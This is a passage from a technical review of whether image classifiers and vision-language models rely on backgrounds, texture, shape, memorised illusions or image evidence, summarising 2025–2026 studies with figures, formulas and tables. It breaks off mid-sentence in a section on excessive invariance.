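Later convolutional networks were still less accurate at new camera locations. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of pictures from Canadian parks in which the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the effect of background by degrees. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps and pasted in objects from 918 categories, which gave nearly a million pictures. To say how far an object was from its new background, they used the last layer of a classifier, which stores a list of weights uᵢ for each category i. The distance between two categories is

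Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

They averaged this distance over ten classifiers, after putting the classifiers' values on a common scale. Each background was assigned the category of the object that had been removed from it, so a sparrow on a background from a hen photograph would count as a close match, and a holster on the same background as a distant one.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested. It dropped by 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings, with an average drop of 14.5. After the researchers accounted for the object's size and position, and for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others, the average drop was still 9.9 points.

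The result depends on how distance is measured. When Bersch and colleagues measured it by the categories' places in WordNet, or by how CLIP encodes their names, accuracy first fell and then rose again. Accuracy declined steadily only when distance was taken from networks that had learned to tell the categories apart. Models that had no part in defining the distance showed the same decline, so the result is not simply circular. The decline is an average across backgrounds, and for 76 of the 260, accuracy tended to rise with distance. These 76 were more often roads, rooms and other human surroundings than natural scenes.

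*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested CLIP on photographs edited to place objects from 33 categories in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the originals. Accuracy barely fell for some categories but fell by more than 50% for others. The image editor may have altered the objects as well as the settings, which could explain part of the drop.

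Recognition of human actions also depends on the setting. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) describes a test on videos that combine a person performing one action with the background from a video of a different action. Given a single frame and 400 possible labels, CLIP's answer matched the person's action in 4.3% of cases and the background video's action in 15.1%. SigLIP2, a newer encoder, gave similar results. When the background came from a weather forecast, 89% of the answers were "presenting weather forecast". However, a single frame often can't show what a person is doing, and CLIP's answer matched neither action in about four fifths of cases.

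These figures are no smaller than those of Xiao and colleagues, but they don't show that the effect has grown, because the two newer object tests used all 1,000 ImageNet categories rather than nine broad ones, which leaves many more ways to be wrong. The best comparison over time is within the study by Bersch and colleagues. ResNets and EfficientNets that were not used to define the distance lost 17.2 points on average, while a group of mostly later designs, such as BEiT and ConvNeXt, lost 13.3. That is a modest improvement, and none of these models is as recent as the best systems of late 2026.

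### One label, different evidence

A model can also give the right label from the background alone. When Bersch and colleagues showed six models only the backgrounds, the models named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 categories closest to the right one, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance.

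Agarwal and colleagues grouped CLIP's patch tokens by similarity to locate the evidence for a label in an ordinary picture. They blocked all attention to one group at a time, in every layer, and measured how far the match between the image and the label fell. CLIP correctly labelled a picture of a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but the evidence came from the water. It mislabelled a jaguar as a cheetah, although the evidence came from the animal. Accuracy alone would suggest that CLIP recognises the ouzel, and might suggest that the background misled it about the jaguar.

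They applied the same method to a collection that divides animal photographs into those with common backgrounds and those with rare ones. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the first set and 46.6% of the second, and it would be natural to blame the backgrounds for the difference. But Agarwal and colleagues traced only 6.23% of the errors in the first set and 7.26% of those in the second to the background. As shares of all the pictures, that is

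0.321 × 6.23% ≈ 2.0%

0.466 × 7.26% ≈ 3.4%

On this count, background evidence explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the sets. Most errors were confusions between animals that look alike. The method may underestimate the background's role, though, because it looks for evidence in favour of the wrong label. If a familiar pasture would have led the model to the right animal, its absence can cause an error in which all the remaining evidence lies on the animal.

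Bersch and colleagues found a similar variety among the correct answers of a single vision transformer. They applied its final classifier to each of the 196 patch tokens to see which category each token favoured. A correct answer was a "clean win" if at least 20 tokens favoured the object's exact category and, among the tokens that favoured either the object or the background, more than three quarters favoured the object. Correct answers with weaker or more mixed support were "contested wins". Clean wins became rarer as the background became more distant, while the number of contested wins changed less.

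So an unchanged label doesn't show that the features behind it stayed the same when the background changed. Nor does a clean win show that the evidence was local. The objects covered about a tenth of the picture on average, yet in clean wins the tokens that favoured the object covered most of the grid. Many of those patches showed only background, so attention must have carried information about the object to them.

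A model that changes its label may still have information about the object. In some of the transformer's errors, many patch tokens still gave the right category but the whole-image token did not. The right category was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. One rule switched to the model's second choice when the patches supporting it were more tightly clustered than those supporting the first. It corrected 4,277 such errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although the researchers chose the rule's settings using the same pictures.

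Work on CLIP's image-level activations supports the same conclusion. A common test, Waterbirds, pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land, and scores a model on the combination it handles worst. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background directions from CLIP's activations raised this worst score by 22.6%. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that the activations of CLIP and SigLIP 2 are close to a sum of an object part and a background part. They used this structure to reach a worst score above 90%, even when every training picture showed a bird on its usual background. The activations must therefore have contained good evidence about the bird, and the errors came largely from how the classifier used them.

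### When the background is good evidence

Background can help identify an object, but it can also mislead. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues against treating every link between an object and its background as spurious. In one of the paper's pictures, a dog is almost impossible to identify without its owners beside it. In another, taken after a snowfall in South Africa, the snow makes a cheetah look like a snow leopard.

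A short calculation shows when it is reasonable to rely on the background. Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a cow or a seal, and that its appearance and its surroundings provide independent evidence. The odds are then

odds of cow to seal = (ratio from the animal) × (ratio from the background)

If a blurred shape in a pasture fits a cow twice as well as a seal, and pasture is 50 times as common behind cows as behind seals, the odds are 2 × 50, or 100 to 1 for a cow. If the same shape is on a beach, and beaches are 50 times as common behind seals as behind cows, the odds are 2/50, or 25 to 1 for a seal. "Seal" is then the best guess, even if the animal turns out to be a cow. In a sharp photograph, the shape might fit a cow 10,000 times as well as a seal. The odds on the beach are then 10,000/50, or 200 to 1 for a cow, so a model that answers "seal" is giving the background too much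 weight.

By this standard, the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested relied too much on backgrounds. On about 35% of the test pictures, a network recognised the original photograph but not the same object on a random background. People can recognise the object itself in most ImageNet photographs, so it usually provides enough evidence. However, some of these failures may come from cutting and pasting the objects.

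The ratios also have to hold where the model is used. Beery and colleagues trained their classifier on a few locations, where a particular hillside could be a good clue to the species, but that clue doesn't help at a new location.

A model loses useful information if it ignores the background altogether. Xiao and colleagues found that training a network on pictures with random backgrounds made it 17.3 points more accurate on such pictures but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Janouskova and colleagues cite a study by Taesiri and colleagues in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the pictures that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong.

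Their own method keeps both kinds of evidence. A detector finds likely objects, and a classifier labels both the cropped object and the whole picture. The system uses the label from the crop if

w × p(crop) > w₁ × p(whole picture)

Here p is the classifier's confidence in its preferred label, w is the detector's score for the crop, and w₁ is the detector's highest score for any object in the picture. In one example, CLIP labelled a crop "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole picture "car" with 80%, and the system correctly chose "car". In another, CLIP labelled a crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%, and the system correctly chose "apple". Across a range of tests, the system was about as accurate as the better label source for each collection. It assumes that more confident labels are more likely to be correct, so it could still choose a wrong label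 for the whole picture if the classifier were very confident in it.

### Texture against shape

A model can also rely partly on the wrong property of the object itself, as when a dog detector responds to fur. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the texture's category, while people tended to name the shape's. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

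Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to this test:

- The "texture" also carried colours and pieces of outline. A picture textured with clocks may contain recognisable bits of clock.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it supplied more evidence than the shape did.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

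They also argue that a choice between two cues doesn't measure how much a model relies on either. Suppose a network gives each category the score

score = 2 × (match in shape) + 3 × (match in texture)

and picks the category with the highest score. An aeroplane-shaped picture with clock texture scores 2 for "aeroplane" and 3 for "clock", so the network always sides with the texture. Now take an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane and remove its texture. "Aeroplane" still scores 2 and everything else scores 0, so the network is right. It would also be right if only the texture remained. In a forced choice it looks completely biased towards texture, yet it can do without texture entirely.

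A second network might use the same scores but answer only when the highest score is at least 4. It would also pick the texture if forced to choose, but it would fail if either cue were removed. The forced choice measures which cue has more influence when the two disagree, so testing whether the model needs a cue requires removing it.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues compared networks with people on 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, removing or weakening one cue at a time. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

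The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, but the second was trained for longer and with more varied changes to the images.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
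| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Disrupting local shape reduced recognition accuracy by far the most, though better training alone nearly halved the reduction for ResNet-50. CLIP's results were closest to those of people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

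This result is more reliable for comparing people with networks, because both saw the same pictures. It is less reliable for comparing one cue with another, because the changes were not equally strong. In the researchers' own measurements, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while a filter much like the one in the experiment left 52% of the texture. A network could therefore seem to depend more on shape partly because shuffling removed a larger share of the shape information than the filter did of the texture.

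Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. To check their effect, the researchers drew only these edges onto unshuffled pictures. With a 4-by-4 grid, the edges alone lowered the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.81, compared with 0.55 for full shuffling. Most of the loss therefore came from the disruption of shape, but the false edges may have caused a sizeable part of the loss.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces cues without eliminating them, and that shape, texture and colour overlap. Fur, for example, is a texture made of many small edges. They also suppressed two cues at a time to test the third on its own. Networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and recognised almost nothing from colour alone. These results support their view that shape is the most useful cue for everyday photographs. They don't settle which cue networks would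 follow in a fair test where cues conflict, so the older finding may still describe a real preference, though a less certain one than many researchers supposed.

### The same network on other kinds of image

The cues a network relies on also depend on what it learned to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of everyday, medical and satellite images, and applied the same changes to all of them. Because the collections have different numbers of categories, they scored accuracy between chance (0) and the accuracy on unchanged images (1):

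relative accuracy = (changed − chance) / (original − chance)

Networks for everyday photographs performed worst when the researchers disrupted local shape. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most medical image collections, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. Chest X-rays are already greyscale. Satellite networks relied more on texture than the other two groups did, probably because fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline. Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite networks rely somewhat more on shape.

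Categories within one network also differed in how much they depended on local shape. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 88% of categories depended more on local shape than on texture. The categories that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, which all have distinctive patterns. So the same network can label two images correctly using different kinds of evidence, even when the background plays no part.

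### Blur, frost and compression

Image quality can change without anyone moving the object or its surroundings. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2 on nine common kinds of change, including JPEG compression, several kinds of blur, and simulated frost. They applied each change at five strengths and compared the encoder's activations for the resulting versions of each picture. After scaling every list of activations to length 1, they calculated three measures:

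cosine measure = (1 − smallest cosine similarity between two versions) / 2

distance measure = (largest distance between two versions) / 2

radius = radius of the smallest ball that contains all the versions

All three run from 0, when the activations don't change, to 1. The distance measure is the square root of the cosine measure, so it adds no information. The radius can differ from both because it depends on all the versions, not just the two furthest apart. If three versions pointed in directions 120 degrees apart, the smallest cosine similarity would be −0.5 and the cosine measure 0.75, but the radius would be 1.

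Defocus blur moved the activations most in the two encoders used to classify ImageNet pictures. Neither the DINOv2 nor the CLIP family was consistently more stable. In the large versions, JPEG compression moved activations less in DINOv2 (average radius 0.038) than in CLIP (0.084), but defocus blur moved them more in DINOv2 (0.146) than in CLIP (0.108). Vision transformers were more stable than convolutional networks of similar size.

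Liu and colleagues describe the encoders as generally not robust, which is hard to judge from the radius alone. Two versions at opposite ends of a ball with a radius of 0.146 have a cosine similarity of 1 − 2 × 0.146², or about 0.96. Whether that is a large or a small change depends on how similar unrelated pictures are. The table shows the effect on results, which is easier to interpret. It gives the drop in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points, for CLIP matching pictures to category names (68.4% on the originals) and for a linear probe on DINOv2 (86.6%). The last column gives the rise in DINOv2's error when estimating depth in rooms, from 0.35 on the originals.

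| Change to the image | CLIP, accuracy lost | DINOv2, accuracy lost | DINOv2, depth error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Random noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 0.03 |

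The changes that moved the activations further generally reduced accuracy more. Across the nine changes, the correlation between average movement and lost accuracy was 0.89 to 0.94, on ImageNet and on a collection of food photographs. Each correlation is based on only nine points, so the trend matters more than the exact figures, and there were exceptions. Defocus blur moved CLIP's activations most, but glass blur reduced its accuracy more on ImageNet. The ranking also depends on how strongly the researchers applied each change, since no common scale relates heavier frost to lower JPEG quality. Edits to brightness and contrast had little effect on accuracy, but they are a poor substitute for real changes in lighting.

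The damage also depended on the task. Frost reduced DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet by only 3 points but raised its error in estimating depth by about a third, far more than any other change did. A frosted picture may keep enough detail for the model to identify a dog but not enough to judge how far away a wall is. The two tasks used different photographs, so this comparison is not exact.

Liu and colleagues then tried to make CLIP more stable through further training. For an original encoder f and a new encoder f′, they minimised

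−cos(f′(x), f′(x changed)) − λ cos(f(x), f′(x))

The first term rewards similar activations for a picture and its compressed version. The second rewards staying close to the original encoder, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 1, the average radius was 0.06 and accuracy on ImageNet was 68.0%, almost the same as before. With λ = 0, the radius fell to 0.01, the most stable result, but accuracy fell to 0.16%. The activations hardly changed with compression, but they no longer contained usable information about what was in the picture.

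## Do vision-language models report a property or its appearance?

Unlike a classifier, which always performs the same task, a vision-language model (VLM) takes a question along with the image, so the question is part of the context. A small adapter converts the vision encoder's activations into tokens for a language model, which combines them with the question and writes an answer.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have fins at their ends, and the line whose fins open outwards looks longer. "Same" is the correct answer to "Which line is longer?" but not to "Which line looks longer?" Pictures of scenes add another ambiguity, between an object's size in the picture and its size in the scene. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several cars that cover equal areas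 of a picture although some are further away, so the furthest car must be the largest in the scene.

Older VLMs hardly reacted to such differences in wording. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, asked models to compare colours based either on pixel values or on human perception. In one type of illusion, two patches with identical pixels look different because of their backgrounds. LLaVA-1.5 gave the answer that matched the pixels in 35.4% of cases when asked about pixel values and 32.4% when asked about human perception. After training on examples of both questions, the figures were 83.9% and 8.1%. So a VLM can learn to distinguish the two questions, but it does not always do so without specific training.

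### Twenty-five illusions and eight wordings

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested whether newer models separate the two questions. Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 classical illusions, with four drawings of each illusion in each of three versions:

- The normal version shows the illusion.
- The reversed version changes the elements that cause the illusion. In 13 of the illusions this makes the other side look longer, larger or lighter. The other 12 involve a yes-or-no question, and the reversed version is another form of the illusion with the same expected answer.
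- The control version leaves those elements out or makes them ineffective.

One of the eight wordings was a neutral question about appearance ("Which line looks longer?"), and another asked for the physical fact ("Which line is actually longer?"). The other six also asked about appearance but added a warning, a false claim, the true answer, a statement that the figure was an illusion, the kind of illusion, or its name.

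Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered with thinking (reasoning before the answer) switched off and on. With three paraphrases of each wording and 16 repeats, each of the four combinations of model and thinking setting gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers, or 460,800 in total. The table shows how often the models gave the illusion answer on the normal and reversed images.

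| Model | Thinking | Asked for the physical fact | Told the truth, then asked how it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | off | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5 | on | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | off | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | on | 0.6% | 87% |

The question therefore determined the answer almost completely. Among the questions about appearance, only the warning reduced the illusion answers, and naming the illusion did not. The models could also detect real differences. When asked the neutral question about control images with a 10% difference, Haiku without thinking chose the correct side 77% of the time, and the other three settings did so at least 99% of the time.

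An "illusion answer" can be correct. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares are the same grey in the image, but one appears to lie in a shadow. That square must have paler paint in the depicted scene, so the answer that it is lighter can be right about the reflectance even though the pixels match.

### Why the reversed images matter

The percentages in the last column have a weakness. After "The two lines are the same length", the question "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to pick a line, and a model might simply prefer to answer "top". For the 13 illusions with two sides, Watanabe therefore counted only the answers that named a side and calculated

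D = (answers naming the illusion side) / (all answers naming a side)

Suppose a model always answers "top". In ten normal images, the illusion makes the top line look longer, so all ten answers match the illusion. In ten reversed images, the illusion makes the bottom line look longer, so none of the answers match. D, the share of answers that match the illusion, is then 10/20, or 0.5. If a model's answers follow the fins instead, all twenty match the illusion and D is 1.

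With thinking off, Haiku's average D was 0.55 after it was given the true answer, so its high rate of illusion answers barely depended on the direction of the illusion. With thinking on, its average D was 0.77. Sonnet averaged 0.81 without thinking and 0.85 with it. Scores varied widely between illusions. With thinking on, Sonnet scored 1.00 on six illusions, including Müller-Lyer and the checker shadow, but 0.50 on two others.

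In a further test, Watanabe falsely told the models that the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger, then asked which side looked larger. On control images, Sonnet agreed with the statement in 84% of the answers that named a side. On illusion images, most such answers followed the illusion instead.

These results show that Sonnet's answers depend on details of the image, but they don't show how. A model could have learned from text that the line with outward-opening fins looks longer, located the fins in each version, and applied that rule. Reversing the image changes the rule's output just as it changes what people see. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot distinguish a human-like effect from learned descriptions of how such figures look.

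### Figures that the models recognised

The models usually gave the illusion answer even for Watanabe's control images, which lacked the details that cause the illusion. The Fraser spiral is made of separate circles that look like a spiral, while the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern seem to move. On the controls for these three figures, the models still reported a spiral or movement in 94% to 100% of calls. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. When the notches are turned outwards, people see no triangle, but the models reported one in 90% to 100% of calls.

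For the yes-or-no illusions, Watanabe subtracted the rate of illusion answers on control images from the rate on illusion images, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. Scores for the Fraser, Pinna-Brelstaff and Ouchi figures were close to zero in all four settings. Sonnet reported the Kanizsa triangle more often on the controls than on the real illusion.

The two models differed on the fifth figure, the rotating snakes. In at least 92% of calls, each model said that the control image rotated. On the real illusion, Sonnet with thinking named the direction that people would see (D = 0.99), while Haiku chose the same direction regardless of the image. Models can therefore give the same answer, "it rotates", by recognising a famous figure or by using details in the drawing.

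After receiving the true answer, Sonnet still showed an effect that depended on the image for 16 of the 25 illusions with thinking and 13 without it. Haiku showed one for 14 with thinking and 6 without it. Watanabe tested two models from one developer and took the human responses from earlier research instead of measuring them on these drawings.

### Perceiving or recalling

A model can also reach the correct physical answer by recalling a famous figure, because in most of these illusions the two things compared are equal. Researchers can detect this by keeping the familiar layout but making the two things physically different, as Shinozaki and colleagues did for 14 illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal red circles look unequal because black circles of different sizes surround them. In the altered version, the red circle that looks larger really is larger.

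GPT-4o correctly answered both the factual question and the question about appearance in 75% of cases on the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for people. Its rate fell to 14.3% on altered versions of the figures it had answered correctly. Claude 3.5's rate fell from 60.7% to zero, while people scored 100% on the altered versions. The models usually answered the appearance question correctly but wrongly said that the circles were actually equal.

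Recall does not fully explain these errors. When the researchers removed the black circles and similar elements, GPT-4o's score on the altered figures rose to 52.4%, but Claude 3.5's rose only to 11.8%. Claude may have generally tended to call similar shapes equal.

Sun, Li and colleagues applied the same idea to 27 illusions and 15 models in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (CVPR 2026). They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as "Are the circles the same size?" and "Are they different?", and gave credit only if the model answered both correctly. The table gives accuracy (%) on the original illusions, on versions with the underlying fact changed, and on matching figures without the elements that cause the illusion.

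| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, changed | Plain, original | Plain, changed | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

The last column compares the size of the change in accuracy on illusions with the change on plain figures:

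R = |illusion original − illusion changed| / |plain original − plain changed|

For GPT-5, this ratio is 87.27/44.31, or 1.97. Sun and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as recall overriding the image, a value near 1 as competition between the two, and a value below 1 as weak vision. The interpretation is convincing for GPT-5 because it detected about half of the changes in plain figures but almost none in the famous ones.

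Low values of R are harder to interpret. Haiku 4.5's accuracy on illusions rose slightly after the change, but R doesn't show this because it uses the absolute value. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on illusions was already so low that it could not fall much, so its R had to be small. The four accuracies are more informative than the ratio.

Sun and colleagues also instructed the models to set aside prior knowledge and judge only by the image. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy on the changed figures rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. They conclude that the model switches between recall and vision.

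The instruction may also have changed how GPT-5 interpreted the question. If it took "direct visual perception" to mean how the circles look, "different" would be a reasonable answer for two equal circles in an Ebbinghaus figure. Its accuracy on equal circles in plain figures stayed at 100%, so it had not simply become more likely to answer "different" regardless of the figure. Asking separately about the fact and the appearance, as Watanabe did, would help settle which explanation is right.

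*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) suggests that the recall may occur because public data contain many captioned illusions but hardly any altered ones. The models Watanabe tested may do better because they are newer than GPT-5 and the Claude models in the table. But Watanabe put real differences only in control images, so Sonnet's near-perfect answers about the physical fact could still come partly from the knowledge that the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are equal.

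### Matching materials under new light and on new shapes

Unlike illusions, which are unusual images, most objects have no textbook answer for a model to recall. *APPCON-BENCH* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested whether VLMs recognise the same material when the light or the object's shape changes. Its 3,000 trials used images of 135 materials rendered on ten shapes under six lighting environments. Twelve open-weight models each answered every trial seven times, and 420 people between them gave seven answers per trial.

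In the simplest task, the observer saw a reference object and chose which of two other objects had the same material. The reference differed from the other two in either lighting or shape, but not both. Qwen3.8-27B was the best model overall.

| Change from the reference | People | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.773 | 0.799 |
| Shape | 0.831 | 0.741 |

Qwen was slightly more accurate than people when the light changed but clearly less accurate when the shape changed. The same pattern appeared in two harder versions of the task, but these reused the same reference and candidates, so they don't independently confirm it. Changing the shape also changed DINOv3's material categories more often than changing the light did. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues caution that their artificial shapes, such as spheres with ridges or bumps, may partly explain Qwen's difficulty.

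A second task added extra visual context to the same trials. The context reportedly helped VLMs on the hardest fifth of trials, especially the smaller models and especially when the shape had changed. But these trials were selected using each model's results without context, and that selection alone can produce an apparent gain.

Suppose a model guesses seven times on every two-way trial. On the 20% of trials where it was least accurate, about 24% of its guesses would be right. New guesses on the same trials would be right 50% of the time, a gain of 26 points without any use of the context. Smaller models, whose answers are closer to guessing, would gain most. Results over all trials avoid this problem. Accuracy rose from 0.634 to 0.669 for Gemma-4-12B and from 0.568 to 0.620 for InternVL3.5-8B, but fell from 0.770 to 0.745 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.802 to 0.773 for people. So context may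 have helped some models but not the most accurate one.

### "Same material, but it looks different"

Another task came closest to Watanabe's two questions. Observers saw two objects and said whether they were made of the same material, which looked glossier, and which looked more metallic. When the materials had different gloss or metal settings, Qwen called them the same in 39.5% of the cases where it reported that both gloss and metallic appearance differed. People did so in 14%.

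Saying that two objects have the same material but look different can make sense, because a change in lighting can have that effect. Even when the settings were identical, new lighting led people to report a difference in gloss in 62.8% of pairs, and Qwen responded similarly. In the 39.5% of cases, however, the materials really were different, so Qwen discounted differences it should have used.

A model that always answered "same" would appear to have perfect constancy in any test that changed only the light. A fair test must also vary the material, as the two-way matching task did. Qwen was far from always answering "same", and it correctly judged whether two materials were the same more often than people did (68.3% against 63.3%). But because it tended to answer "same", some of its stable answers may not depend on recognising the material.

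### Colour, size and shape in 155 models

The largest survey of constancy in VLMs covers many more models but has less control over the images. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on questions about colour under changed light, size at different distances, and shape from different angles. Most of the material was photographs and videos. Average accuracy was 0.588 for colour, 0.584 for size and 0.723 for shape.

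Larger models generally did better, with the fitted trend rising about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but size explained only 28% of the variation between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, were among the leading systems, with scores above 0.90. The averages therefore describe earlier models, including many small ones, and are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

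Models may also score well on familiar objects by relying on what those objects are usually like. A round plate seen at an angle produces an ellipse in the image, but a model can answer "round" because plates usually are. This could contribute to the higher score for shape. Changes in viewpoint strongly affect the features of many encoders, so a stable answer about a plate does not show that the underlying features were stable. The paper leaves open whether the models' constancy reflects real invariance or only regularities in their training data.

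### Three routes to a right answer

Suppose a VLM correctly answers that a strawberry photographed in blue light is red. It could have reached this answer in at least three ways:

- From the image, by using the surroundings to discount the blue light.
- From learned facts, because strawberries are usually red.
- By reasoning in words that everything in the picture looks bluish, that the light must be blue, and that the strawberry's own colour must therefore be redder than it appears.

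Only the first route requires visual features that already separate the paint from the light. For the third, the encoder could supply features for image colour and overall tint, and the language model could infer the paint's colour from them.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on the image or on learned facts by using pictures in which the two disagree. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. The models answered the first question well but got the second right only 18% to 56% of the time, often naming the colour in the picture instead.

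Using only pictures for which both answers were correct, the team then copied the activations of individual attention heads from a run with one question into a run with the other and recorded how the answer changed. Fewer than 5% of the heads had the largest effect. Setting the outputs of the heads that promoted the switch to zero changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture.

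This is direct evidence that the two questions depend on partly different computations. Some interventions can still change the answers about the picture. When the team chose heads by changing the picture instead of the question, removing those heads altered up to 40.6% of these answers. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports a related experiment on LLaVA-NeXT. Strengthening some heads and weakening others moved the share of answers that followed stored knowledge to 74%, and the reverse change moved it to 16%.

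An unfamiliar image makes it harder for a model to recall an answer. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a little-known figure in which a short sloping line points at the top dot in a column of 11. On average, the 131 people tested thought the line pointed between the fourth and fifth dots. Five VLMs also answered too low, and none of the four models asked to name the figure could.

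In one of the five, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a linear probe on the encoder's output recovered the target to within about 0.7 of a dot, while the model's answers were wrong by 4 to 6 dots. Much of the error therefore seems to arise after the encoder. The researchers also estimated the top-ranked digit at each layer of the language model. It was 1, the correct digit, in the middle layers but 5 in the late ones.

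That last result is less secure because 1 is also the first number in any list, so a model might favour it without using the image. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a line that points at a dot in the middle of the column. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* supports this result with a test in which the correct answer varies. The 2026 study used probes to look for the true count in pictures that contradicted a familiar number, such as a picture of a dog with five legs. When Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar number, a middle layer strongly favoured the true one 49.8% of the time in the smaller model and 62.5% in the larger.

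A model can therefore have good visual information and still answer wrongly, or answer correctly without that information. A probe's result can also differ from the model's answer for a simple reason, such as the model's preference for certain words. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) compares probes with answers corrected for such preferences, and also removes the image to check how much of the performance depends on it.

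The contribution of reasoning is harder to isolate. Watanabe compared answers with thinking off and on. Thinking raised Haiku's D for the neutral question from 0.54 to 0.79, so its image-dependent answers relied heavily on thinking. Sonnet reached 0.72 without it. However, a model can still reason within its layers when it writes nothing down, and Watanabe had only summaries of the thinking. Where researchers can edit the full reasoning, they could replace "the light is blue" with "the light is white" and leave the photograph unchanged. If the reported colour of the strawberry then changed, the answer would depend on that written step.

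## Does a stable response show that a model represents the property?

A stable response is evidence that a model represents a property only if the response also changes when the property does. A fair test of constancy therefore has to vary the material as well as the light. Even a response that meets both conditions may have no effect on the rest of the model, and philosophers disagree about what else representation requires.

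### Stability that comes from ignoring evidence

In the 2010s, most research on adversarial examples (images made to fool a model) looked for tiny changes that alter a classifier's answer although a person would still see the same object. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite failure. If f gives a network's activations and o gives the category a person would choose, excessive invariance occurs when

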